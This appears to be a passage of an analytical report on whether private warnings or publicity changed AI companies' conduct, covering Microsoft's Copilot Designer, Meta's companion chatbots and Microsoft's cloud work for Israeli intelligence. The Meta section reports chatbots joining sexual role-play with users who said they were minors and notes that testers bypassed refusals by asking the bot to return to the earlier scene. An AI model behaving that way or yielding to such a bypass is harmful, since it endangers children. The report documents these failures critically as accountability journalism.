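Few cases have such a clear order of events. The complaint came from one identified person who signed and dated his letters. His internal post survives in full, so readers can compare what he told Microsoft privately with what it later changed. Two of the prompts Microsoft blocked in March, for "pro choice" and for teenagers with assault rifles, match examples in that post. Microsoft left both prompts available for the three weeks after he posted it, then blocked them within two days of the CNBC report.

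Microsoft explained the new blocks by saying it was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments and putting additional controls in place". That was surely true in general. It had strengthened Designer's safeguards in late January, after the Swift pictures, though it said it had found no evidence that its tool had made them. But it is hard to believe the timing of the new blocks was a coincidence, even for a company that changes its filters often, because CNBC had found Jones's prompts still working when it prepared its report, and the blocks covered several of those prompts at once.

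It is harder to tell which of the events of 6 March prompted the changes. Microsoft faced a news report, a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a letter to its own directors on the same day. The letter to the directors would have been private had Jones not given it to the press. A board committee is unlikely to have ordered changes to a word filter within two days, but fear of the FTC could have made the product team act faster. The timing suggests at most that going outside the company worked, with the press and the regulator both contributing.

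The prompts that CNBC used in March still worked despite earlier publicity. In January, GeekWire had reported Jones's letter to the lawmakers, and Piltch had published an article about offensive and infringing pictures from several generators, including Microsoft's. The January coverage of Jones concerned a technique he had not disclosed, and both companies denied that it worked. In March, reporters had exact phrases that readers could type themselves, so Microsoft had an obvious way to respond and could not easily deny the problem. Windows Central remarked that Microsoft often adjusts Copilot's safeguards only after pictures make headlines. That fits this case and the Swift pictures, but outsiders would seldom hear of a filter that Microsoft changed quietly.

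Microsoft might also say that it had more urgent work. Axios observed that some of the pictures were less dangerous than others and that people could easily find many like them on social media or through a search engine. That would be a fair reason not to withdraw the product, and perhaps to take some time over individual prompts, but it is a weaker reason to leave the app rated as suitable for everyone. Better filters were also possible. Jones said that ChatGPT used the same image model, but that its own safeguards already dealt with many of the problems (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*).

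Microsoft was able to block these phrases within two days, so cost and technical difficulty do not explain why it had not done so after the February post. Jones may have made a fix less likely by attaching his examples to a demand that Microsoft withdraw the whole product. A manager who thought that demand unreasonable could have dismissed the message without passing the examples to the people who maintained the filters.

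### The product and the complaint by 2026

Microsoft updated some safety features but never took Copilot Designer off the market, according to *Shane Jones*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Google had gone further in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from making any pictures of people after users posted historically inaccurate pictures it had made. Jones cited Google's decision to Microsoft's board as an example to follow.

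The FTC confirmed in March 2024 that it had received Jones's letter and declined to comment further. AIWI's *Case Studies*, an index last updated in March 2026, gives the outcome of his case only as "Changes to product". It lists public and regulatory scrutiny for each of the other five named whistleblower cases. AIWI compiled the index from public sources and did not contact the companies, so it could have missed a private inquiry by the regulator or the board. The index lists Jones as still working at Microsoft.

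## Meta's companion chatbots and children

In early 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released chatbots that could act as a user's friend or romantic partner. That winter, members of its child safety staff warned that some of these characters would sexualise minors. Their warnings reached senior executives, whereas some of Shane Jones's reports at Microsoft may have got no further than an email address. Employees say that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, settled several of the disputes himself. Staff won one important restriction privately in late 2024. Meta made more changes in 2025, after reporters contacted it, and in 2026, when the state of New Mexico took it to trial over child safety.

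### The bots and the rules Meta relaxed

Meta AI, the company's main assistant, appears in the search bar of its apps and can answer questions or chat. Users can also make their own bots with Meta's AI Studio, giving each a personality and a back story. Meta recommends popular ones to other people. The fullest account of how the company developed both is The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (26 April 2025). Meta's product staff hoped people would use the bots to plan holidays or get help with history homework. According to people who worked on the bots, most users wanted companionship, which often meant romance.

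Meta at first set strict limits on racy conversation. The Journal's sources trace the loosening of those limits to a 2023 contest at Defcon, a hacker conference, where people tried to make different companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's chatbot was much harder to provoke than its rivals' but also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. Meta loosened the rules and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. The Journal reported that none of Meta's main competitors allowed their bots such a full range of social interaction.

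Meta also paid celebrities, sometimes as much as seven figures, for the right to use their voices. They included the actors Kristen Bell, Judi Dench and John Cena. People familiar with the deals said Meta had promised not to use the voices in sexually explicit conversations.

The most serious dispute was over users' ages. Anyone aged 13 or over could use Meta AI, including its romantic role-play. Meta's guide for parents described its AI tools as "available to everyone" and did not mention companionship or romance, so parents who read it would not have known to ask about either.

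### Warnings from the safety staff

The best evidence of what happened before the concerns became public comes from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained messages between Meta employees through discovery, the part of a case in which each side must hand over relevant documents. His office's filing became public on 26 January 2026, a week before the trial. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quoted from it at length.

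In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to market a product that created under-18 romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block adults from making such characters because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, head of global policy until early 2025, worried that sexual conversation could become teenagers' main use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked in an email, and he predicted a backlash. All three were among the most senior people at Meta responsible for the subject, and they objected in writing at the time.

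The messages are weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg decided, because he wrote none of them. In February 2024, an employee whose name is redacted in the filing wrote that Zuckerberg believed the companions should not have explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults should not be able to use under-age characters for romance. According to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to emphasise choice and non-censorship, and to let adults have racier conversations about sex. In March, one employee told another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", meaning generative AI, the technology behind the bots. The employee wrote that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused and had said the decision was Zuckerberg's.

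The attorney general alleged, based on these messages, that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable guardrails. This is the plaintiff's interpretation of documents it selected. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused the state of cherry-picking. He said that even this selection showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit bots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-age romantic characters. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* presented the two accounts as compatible, and they are, because an executive can oppose explicit chats with children and still refuse to give parents a way to turn the chatbots off.

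If Stone's defence is right and Zuckerberg gave those directions in February 2024, Meta had not carried them out a year later. When the Journal began its tests in January 2025, Meta AI took part in sexual scenarios with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. In April, adults could still have romantic role-play with bots that described themselves as high-school age.

The public has probably not seen all the relevant messages. Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*, a digest of another outlet's report, describes motions in which the state complained that Meta refused to hand over all its internal chatbot records. Meta's lawyers had replied that the records were irrelevant and went beyond an earlier court order. Records that remain private could make Zuckerberg look better or worse.

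### What staff won without publicity

The newspaper's anonymous sources describe a longer dispute than the emails do. They said Meta went ahead with the exception for romantic role-play after staff had warned that it would give adults access to sexualised under-age characters, and children access to bots that would act out sexual fantasies with them. By autumn 2024 Zuckerberg was pressing managers to build more humanlike bots faster and asking why the bots needed such strict conversational limits. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," employees recalled him saying.

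Safety staff concluded that they could not get rid of romantic role-play altogether, so they asked Meta to stop bots from impersonating minors and to keep under-age users away from any bot capable of sexual role-play. Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to limit companionship bots to older teenagers. Late in 2024, after staff had campaigned for a long time and enlisted more senior executives, he agreed to bar accounts registered to teenagers from bots that other users had made. The Journal attributed this account to employees and to documents from the time. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

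If this account is right, private pressure produced a substantive change before either of the big press investigations of the bots. That contradicts the strong claim that publicity is necessary for change. The evidence is better than anonymous testimony alone, though outsiders cannot read the documents. New Mexico's child safety suit was already under way, however, and may have made it easier for staff to persuade executives.

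The concession was partial, because teenagers could still use Meta AI, which had the same capacity for sexual role-play, and adults could still find characters such as "Submissive Schoolgirl". Even this concession had required the support of senior executives, which would not encourage a junior employee with the same worry to raise it.

### The Journal's tests and Meta's objection

People familiar with the staff's concerns described them to reporters. The Journal then held hundreds of conversations with the bots over several months, using accounts of different ages. Meta AI would join in sexual scenarios even when the tester first gave an age and a school grade. In one test, it used Cena's voice to describe a sexual encounter to a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. Some user-made bots posed as children and took part in romantic scenarios with users who said they were adults.

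Meta AI often refused such requests or tried to change the subject, for example to building a snowman, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. The bots also used personal details in ways a child might find convincing. One that claimed to be a high-school student suggested meeting at a real café within six blocks of the reporter's location.

A Meta spokesman called the use described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and complained about people who spend hours manipulating the company's products. The tests don't show how often real teenagers had such conversations. Reporters trying to produce bad results will get more of them than ordinary users will, and the newspaper printed only selected exchanges, without saying how often its attempts succeeded.

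But the objection doesn't fit well with what Meta's own employees had found. One had written in an internal note that "within a few prompts" the AI would break its rules and produce inappropriate content, even for a user who claimed to be 13. Asking a bot to go back to the previous scene is also simple enough that a curious teenager could think of it, and Clegg had expected many teenagers to want this sort of conversation.

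### Changes made before the article appeared

Meta changed its chatbots after the Journal shared its findings but before it published them, so the article could describe the changes. Fortune (2025) gave a slightly different order, reporting that the changes came after a "bombshell report". Meta created a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, which would go no further than kissing. It also sharply reduced the bots' capacity for explicit audio in the celebrity voices. Some characters that had claimed to be under age began to describe themselves as "ageless", though not consistently.

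The threat of publication explains Meta's sudden action better than new information does. A company that receives a reporter's questions knows that publicity is coming. Meta learned little from the questions, because the tests largely confirmed what its safety staff had already concluded and had argued about with top executives.

Fear of a contract dispute is another possible explanation for the limits on celebrity voices, but it does not explain the separate version for teenagers. The bots had used Kristen Bell's voice to act out romantic scenes as Princess Anna from the Disney film *Frozen*, and Disney said it had demanded that Meta immediately stop this misuse of its characters. Meta had also given the actors assurances.

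In tests after these changes, just before publication, Meta AI still often allowed romantic scenarios with users who said they were under age. In February the newspaper had sent Meta transcripts in which a character called "Submissive Schoolgirl" steered users towards fantasies about a child. The character was still available two months later.

Politicians reacted quickly to the article. On 29 April members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg that they were "appalled", and accused Meta of putting profit before children despite internal concerns. The South Carolina Attorney General's office (2025) sent a letter in late May that relied on the same reporting. Neither letter can have caused the April changes, because Meta had already made them.

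### The written rules that Reuters obtained

In August 2025 Reuters revealed a Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say to children. "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" was more than 200 pages long and guided the employees who built and trained Meta's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, were among those who had approved it, according to Global News, which carried the Reuters report.

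In the section of its standards on users who describe themselves as children, Meta had written, "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* quoted an example of output that Meta deemed acceptable, which described a child's body as "a work of art". The Decoder (2025) reported that one such example concerned an eight-year-old. Elsewhere, the standards allowed bots to generate false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

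Meta had defined "acceptable" as the limit of what a bot could produce, which was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A company that trains a chatbot needs such limits, and some examples in a document like this will always look bad out of context. It is hard to see what context would justify a rule that bots may hold sensual conversations with children, though context might excuse a clumsy example about a contentious political topic.

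Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said it had removed the passages that allowed bots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent it questions earlier that month. It also called their inclusion an error, but several departments had approved the standards. The people who signed off on the 200 pages may not have read every example. But Sinha, Davis and Clegg had all objected to sexualised or romantic bots in 2024, so the company had good reason to check this section.

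The standards also make Meta's April defence less convincing. The company had dismissed the newspaper's tests as an extreme and hypothetical use of its product while its own rules allowed romantic conversation with children, so a chatbot could have such a conversation without being manipulated into it. The rules do not prove that Meta permitted the explicit scenes in the tests, since "sensual" need not mean sexual.

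The timing of the removal is the best evidence in this case that publicity, or the prospect of it, had a direct effect. The passages were still there after the April article, the senators' letter and the letter from South Carolina. Meta removed them within weeks of learning that a reporter had the text. The change closely matched the reporter's questions, and Meta said the questions prompted it. General outrage about the bots had not been enough to get the passages removed, though perhaps few people with the power to remove them had looked at them since April.

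### Congress, regulators and teenagers' access

From August the pressures on Meta came closer together, so it is harder to tell which of them mattered. That month Hawley (2025), a US senator, gave Meta until 19 September to hand over every draft and final version of the standards, along with documents about how it blocked romantic exchanges with users under 18. Another senator, Markey, cited the Reuters report when he "again" urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots altogether. The word "again" suggests that his earlier request had achieved little on its own.

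In an update to its article of 15 August, The Decoder reported that Meta was changing its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers and conversations about self-harm. This concerned what the bots would do, so it went further than deleting a paragraph from a rulebook. It was also stricter than the April version for teenagers, which had still allowed kissing. The press report and the political reaction to it both probably contributed to the change.

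By November the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from seven companies about the harm chatbots might do to children and teenagers, as Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported. California's governor had recently signed legislation on chatbots, and families and other users had begun to sue chatbot makers. The industry-wide inquiry gave Meta a reason to act apart from the prospect of more press coverage of its own chatbots.

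In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in all its apps worldwide, saying it was preparing a new version for them. Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026) observed that the suspension coincided with the start of the New Mexico trial. Meta announced the suspension the week before the attorney general's filing exposed the staff emails, so coverage of the emails cannot have prompted it. But Meta knew what it had handed over in discovery and could expect the state to use it. No new exposé of the bots as large as the two in 2025 preceded the suspension. The approaching trial is therefore a more likely cause than the press, although the company may also have been thinking of the FTC and the new laws.

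It is unclear how much access teenagers still had before the suspension. Zuckerberg had reportedly agreed more than a year earlier to bar registered teenagers from user-made bots. Either the ban did not cover other characters, or Meta had not fully enforced it.

In April 2026 Meta announced that parents would be able to see the topics their children discuss with its AI. At least two years earlier, in the exchange that the state later filed, staff had asked for a stronger control that would let parents turn the technology off. The announcement came about a month after Meta lost the first part of the New Mexico trial and shortly before the second, in which the state would ask a judge to order changes to Meta's platforms.

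### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico sued Meta on 5 December 2023, before the companions' release, over the sexual exploitation of children and the design of Facebook and Instagram. The state brought the chatbots into the case later, after they had become a national scandal, and press coverage may have encouraged it to do so.

On 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. The penalty was $375 million, based on the maximum of $5,000 per violation. The jury was deciding whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms, so the verdict does not settle whether Zuckerberg overruled his safety staff on chatbots. Meta disagreed with the verdict and said it would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026).

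At the end of April, New Mexico's attorney general asked a court to order changes to how Meta runs its platforms for children. Meta threatened to withdraw Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp from the state (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico*). Meta was willing to make changes voluntarily that month, but much less willing to have a court require them.

On 6 August, after a second trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms had substantially contributed to a public nuisance, in this case harm to young people's mental health and safety across the state (First Judicial District Court of New Mexico, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, which brought the total, with the jury's penalty, to $942 million. PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico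 $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (October 2026) reports a fine for deception about privacy on Facebook, not over the chatbots.

The 67-page decision discusses chatbots in only a few paragraphs. The judge relied on an expert on online child exploitation, who described how adults and adolescents could use the bots for sexualised conversations. He did not cite the emails from Sinha, Davis or Clegg. The New Mexico Department of Justice's summary of the state's victory, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), does not list chatbots among the main reforms.

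Biedscheid was not persuaded by a version of the argument Meta had made to the press in 2025. He noted that the company had spent much of the trial explaining how often adolescents get round its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use chatbots as instructed. He considered harmful misuse of the bots foreseeable. Meta must prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. It must also stop adults there from using a bot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with anyone under 18.

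The judge also found that Meta had made "significant improvements" to its protections for adolescents during the litigation. This somewhat supports the view that the lawsuit caused changes before it produced an order, though he did not say that Meta made them because of the case. During the order's term, Meta cannot weaken the minimum protections he set for teenagers' accounts unless the state or the court agrees, a guarantee that its voluntary changes did not carry.

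Enforcing the chatbot rule will depend heavily on Meta's ability to work out who is under 18. The limits Meta introduced in April 2025 applied to accounts registered to teenagers, so a child who had given a false age could avoid them. Under the order, Meta must treat users it believes are under 18 as minors until they prove otherwise. The judge declined to require stricter proof of age from young users, partly because a federal privacy law restricts the collection of children's data. He also refused to appoint an independent monitor. Meta will instead report to the court twice a year, and the state can return to court if it thinks Meta has not complied.

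The order covers only New Mexico and lasts five years, not counting time spent on any appeal if Meta pays a bond. Elsewhere, Meta itself chose to suspend teenagers' access to AI characters, and from the start it described the suspension as a pause until a new version was ready. In January 2024, Sinha and Davis had wanted to stop adults from creating under-age romantic companions, and the New Mexico court imposed a similar restriction more than two and a half years later.

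## Microsoft's cloud services to Israeli military intelligence

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had cut off part of the Israeli military's access to its cloud storage and AI services. Seven weeks earlier, journalists had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft staff had been campaigning against the company's military contracts since at least May 2024, and the company had already carried out one review and cleared itself. Unlike Meta's safety staff, who argued mostly in emails and meetings, the Microsoft campaigners protested in public from early on, so their case is better evidence of how publicity works than of how companies respond to private concerns.

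Publicity can give a company facts that it lacked or had not looked for. It can also pressure the company to act by angering staff, customers or investors, even if the company learns nothing new. A detailed private report might have worked just as well if Microsoft mainly lacked facts, but the company could have ignored the same report for years if it mainly lacked a reason to act. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the facts prompted the company to act, though he had an interest in saying so.

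### The staff campaign

Microsoft rents out storage and computing power in its data centres through Azure, its cloud platform. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, wants the company to stop selling Azure to the Israeli military. The group collected signatures for a petition, and in May 2024 it protested outside Build, Microsoft's annual conference for software developers.

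Some employees protested at company events. In February 2025 Microsoft removed five of them from a staff meeting with Satya Nadella, the chief executive. At the company's 50th-anniversary event in April, one protester called Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI business, a "war profiteer", and another interrupted Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft releases statement amidst Israel Gaza situation*. Both protesters had left the company by the time that article appeared. In May employees complained that internal emails containing words such as "Palestine" and "Gaza" were not arriving. Microsoft said it had tried to reduce mass political emails to colleagues who had not asked for them.

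Microsoft also dismissed several employees involved in the protests. Most employers would discipline someone for interrupting a speech, whatever the subject, so these dismissals do not prove that Microsoft punished people for using its internal channels. The dismissals could still have made colleagues more nervous about asking questions.

### What the first review could not see

Microsoft answered its critics in an unsigned post on 15 May 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). It said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm to find further facts. It said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI technologies to target or harm people in Gaza, and none that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* that the post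 appeared to be the company's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war. Protests and press reports had therefore helped to make Microsoft disclose its involvement, but they had not changed any contract.

Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. It also could not see the Israeli government's main cloud systems, which are supplied by other companies, including Google and Amazon under a contract called Project Nimbus. The critics quoted in eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?* were unconvinced by the review, and Microsoft had not named the outside firm.

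Neither gap explains why the review missed Unit 8200's recordings, which journalists later traced to Azure and so to Microsoft's own data centres. There, a cloud provider knows who pays for an account, which services the customer uses, and how much data it stores in which country. The provider's engineers and sales staff also write emails about the work. But Microsoft says it does not open a customer's files in this kind of investigation. It could therefore discover a huge military account in Europe without learning that the files were phone calls, unless an employee knew and said so.

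The review also seems to have focused on the wrong question. In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) had reported that the Israeli military used Azure to compile information from mass surveillance, including phone calls and text messages, and that several Azure subscriptions belonged to Unit 8200. AP repeated both findings in September in a story reprinted as Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*. Microsoft's May post was mainly about targeting and harm, although the company knew that its staff were also worried about surveillance. In the post, Microsoft said that militaries typically use their own or defence companies' software for the types of surveillance "that have been the subject of our employees' questions".

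That sentence is the best evidence that staff raised a concern inside the company and Microsoft failed to deal with it. Microsoft may well have been right about what armies usually do, but an army that runs its own surveillance software can still rent another company's servers to hold the results.

### What the journalists found

The Guardian published its investigation on 6 August 2025 with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The joint report, which +972 Magazine ran as *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, drew on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked Microsoft documents obtained by the Guardian. In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, met Nadella at Microsoft's headquarters and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit had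 until then used its own servers to store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, and Azure allowed it to store the calls of millions.

Several of the intelligence sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Three said the unit had also used the recordings to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. One officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it looked in the recordings for an excuse.

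The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft was storing 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. It is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of other army units had also bought Azure services. Tech Times' *Microsoft Removes Israel General Manager* (2026) described all 200 million hours as intercepted calls, which the evidence does not establish.

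It is harder to establish what Microsoft knew. The documents summarising the 2021 meeting did not mention Palestinians, and a spokesperson said that Nadella had attended for only ten minutes. One intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had a clearer idea, because the unit told them that it had run out of server space and that the files were audio. "It's pretty clear what it is," the source said. This is a single anonymous account, but another leaked document described daily contact between Microsoft's engineers and the unit, so at least some employees could have asked. The company also had a financial reason not to ask, because it expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

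Before publication, Microsoft told the reporters that it had never been aware of its services being used to surveil civilians or collect their calls, and cited its external review in support. It said any allegation that its leadership had been involved in the project was false. After publication, the Israeli military went further and said that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and never had. Within two months, Microsoft's own findings contradicted the military's statement.

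### What Microsoft disabled, and what it kept selling

On 15 August, nine days after the article, Microsoft updated its May post and opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft said the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations" that deserved a full and urgent review.

Six weeks later, while the review was still going on, Smith sent all staff a memo, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). It reported evidence that supported "elements" of the Guardian's article, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled "specified" subscriptions, including the use of particular cloud storage and AI services, for one unit within the ministry. Smith did not name the unit or list the subscriptions, and no such list appears in Microsoft's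 final report.

The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*, relaying the Guardian's reporting, identified the unit as Unit 8200. The company had reportedly told Israeli officials that the unit broke Microsoft's terms of service by storing surveillance data on Azure. In its public documents, Microsoft says it acted to ensure compliance with its terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but it never says that Unit 8200 broke them.

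The cut-off was substantive but narrow. Smith said that it did not affect Microsoft's cyber security work for Israel. In June 2026 the company was still providing the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI services, including language translation. It had listed the same services in almost the same words in May 2025. Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide* cites Middle East Eye's finding that Microsoft also has a software licence contract with the ministry, signed in 2024 and running until 2027. The Israeli budget report behind that finding does not specify the software or the units using it.

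The cut-off may also have done little for the people in the recordings. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, and the data appeared to have left the Netherlands soon after the August article. If so, the unit moved its archive before Microsoft disabled anything. *Wir sind alle Komplizen*, a commentary in the German newspaper taz, discusses a later Guardian report that the Israeli military uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon platform for facial recognition. The commentary calls scruples like Microsoft's an exception because the business is too profitable.

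### New facts or more pressure

Smith thanked the Guardian in his memo, although Microsoft's spokesperson had denied much of its article seven weeks earlier. He wrote that the newspaper's reporting relied partly on sources outside Microsoft who "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments", and that this had helped the review. Microsoft's August update gave the same explanation before the company knew what the review would find, so Smith did not invent it afterwards.

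The order of events gives him some support. Microsoft was already under pressure between May and July 2025. An engineer interrupted Nadella's keynote at Build and accused Microsoft of "killing Palestinians". Sixty investors, together holding $80 million of its shares, asked it to review how it monitored customers who misuse its AI. The BDS Movement's *Boycott Microsoft's Xbox* had made the company a priority target. Microsoft did not disable any services in response. Within two months of one detailed article, it disabled some services of the kind the article had described. The protesters wanted it to end all its work for the Israeli military, which it did not do.

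However, a company that wanted only to quiet its critics might have made the same choice. Cutting off one unit let Microsoft say that it enforced its rules and still keep most of the business.

The bigger problem with Smith's account is that Microsoft already had many of the facts. The leaked documents were its own. The second review relied entirely on the company's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, which were enough to confirm the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Microsoft could have searched the same records in the spring, when AP had already linked Unit 8200 to Azure. It probably could not have learned what the files contained without people from Israeli intelligence. The Guardian supplied that information and led Microsoft to facts in its own records that it had not looked for.

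Smith's account was also convenient for Microsoft. He blamed the first review's failure on respect for customers' privacy, when a poor search may have been at least as important. He gave the credit to journalists, and a company that had been dismissing protesters would not want to suggest that protest worked.

The reporters' questions before publication offer a rough test of whether Microsoft would act on the allegations while they were still private. Microsoft knew at least the outline of the allegations when its spokesperson denied them, but it announced a review only after the article was published. Meta, by comparison, changed its chatbots while the Journal was still preparing its story. Microsoft may have had only a few days to respond, or seen much less detail than the article contained. But if the facts alone had been enough, the company might have been expected to tell the reporters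 that it would look into them.

The largest protests at headquarters came later. Around 20 August, workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment in Redmond, which KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) revisited a year later. A few days after the encampment began, protesters occupied Smith's office. Two were current employees, and Microsoft dismissed them. Microsoft had already announced the second review, so these protests cannot have caused it. They could have sped up the outcome or made it harder for Microsoft to repeat its May answer. Smith addressed his memo to employees and began by acknowledging that many of them cared about the subject.

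European law is the most plausible rival explanation. Much of the data was stored in the Netherlands and Ireland, and Microsoft worried about legal and regulatory risks in Europe, according to The Decoder's summary of a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. Israel's justice ministry had already warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. But the legal risk had existed for as long as the data was there, and it became urgent when regulators and campaigners found out about the data, so the legal pressure on Microsoft came partly from publicity.

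The most likely explanation is that Microsoft needed the Guardian's details to know what to look for, and that it looked because those details were public. A private report with the same details might have had the same effect, but hardly anyone could have written one. It would have required leaked documents from Microsoft and testimony from serving or former intelligence officers, who had no obvious reason to talk to the company's legal department.

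### The final report and a new channel

In August 2025 Microsoft promised to publish the review's factual findings. In early June 2026 it released its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The findings take up only a few paragraphs and add little to Smith's memo. Neither Microsoft nor Covington had looked at the contents of the military's files. The Decoder observed that this left open exactly what Unit 8200 had stored and how the military used it.

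The summary also omits the changes at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Its head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026 after four years, and Microsoft temporarily put the subsidiary under its French office. Globes linked his departure to an inquiry into whether the Israeli office had been open with headquarters about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* reported that Microsoft declined to comment on the inquiry and referred Globes to its earlier announcement that Haimovich would step down.

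If Globes was right, some people at Microsoft knew more than their superiors did, and the Guardian told headquarters things that Microsoft's local subsidiary had not. That would strengthen Smith's account. But it suits headquarters to blame the local office, and Microsoft has published nothing that would let outsiders check.

The summary sets out five steps, most of which were still unfinished. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026) treated them as a tightening of the company's checks on national security contracts. Microsoft was "well underway" with changes to how it reviews such contracts before signing them, and was "taking a closer look" at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. It also planned to reconsider its policies when political circumstances change and to give staff more guidance on acceptable use. These steps remain promises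 because outsiders cannot yet see what Microsoft refuses to sell because of them.

The fifth step was already in place. In autumn 2025 Smith announced a new section of Microsoft's internal reporting site, called "Trusted Technology Review", where any employee can report a suspected breach of the company's policies on developing or deploying technology. Reports can be anonymous, and the company's rules against retaliation apply. One group runs the channel, follows up on reports and passes them to other teams where appropriate. Having a group responsible for follow-up is an improvement on the email address that Shane Jones complained about, but the summary includes no deadline, no commitment to tell employees the outcome, and no figures on how many have used the channel.

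The channel might not have exposed Unit 8200's recordings, because an employee with an Israeli security clearance may be legally forbidden to tell headquarters, even anonymously, what a military customer is doing. The planned review of clearances could matter more in such a case, but Microsoft has said very little about what it will change.

Some employees still prefer to protest. Domani's *La protesta pro Gaza di un lavoratore Microsoft* reported that in June 2026 an employee at one of Microsoft's data centres in northern Italy resigned and emailed thousands of colleagues, accusing the company of conspiring with the Israeli army. The group No Azure for Apartheid supported him. Earlier that month it had disrupted Microsoft's Build conference for the third year in a row, according to The Arab Daily News' *NO AZURE FOR APARTHEID* (2026).

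Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and other human rights groups wrote privately to Microsoft, asking it to suspend business that contributed to serious abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. They published the letter on 10 October 2025 (Human Rights Watch, *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses*, 2025). Neither sending the letter nor publishing it had a visible effect on the contracts, since eight months later Microsoft still said it provided the ministry with the same range of services. The groups were asking for much more than the end of one unit's subscriptions, and the letter relied on facts that the Guardian had already made public.

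Microsoft's remaining work for the Israeli military may also shrink. According to Globes, the defence ministry wants to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026 and has already moved much of its cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. The cut-off of services to one unit gives the ministry good reason to look for other suppliers, so Microsoft could lose more military work than it chose to give up.

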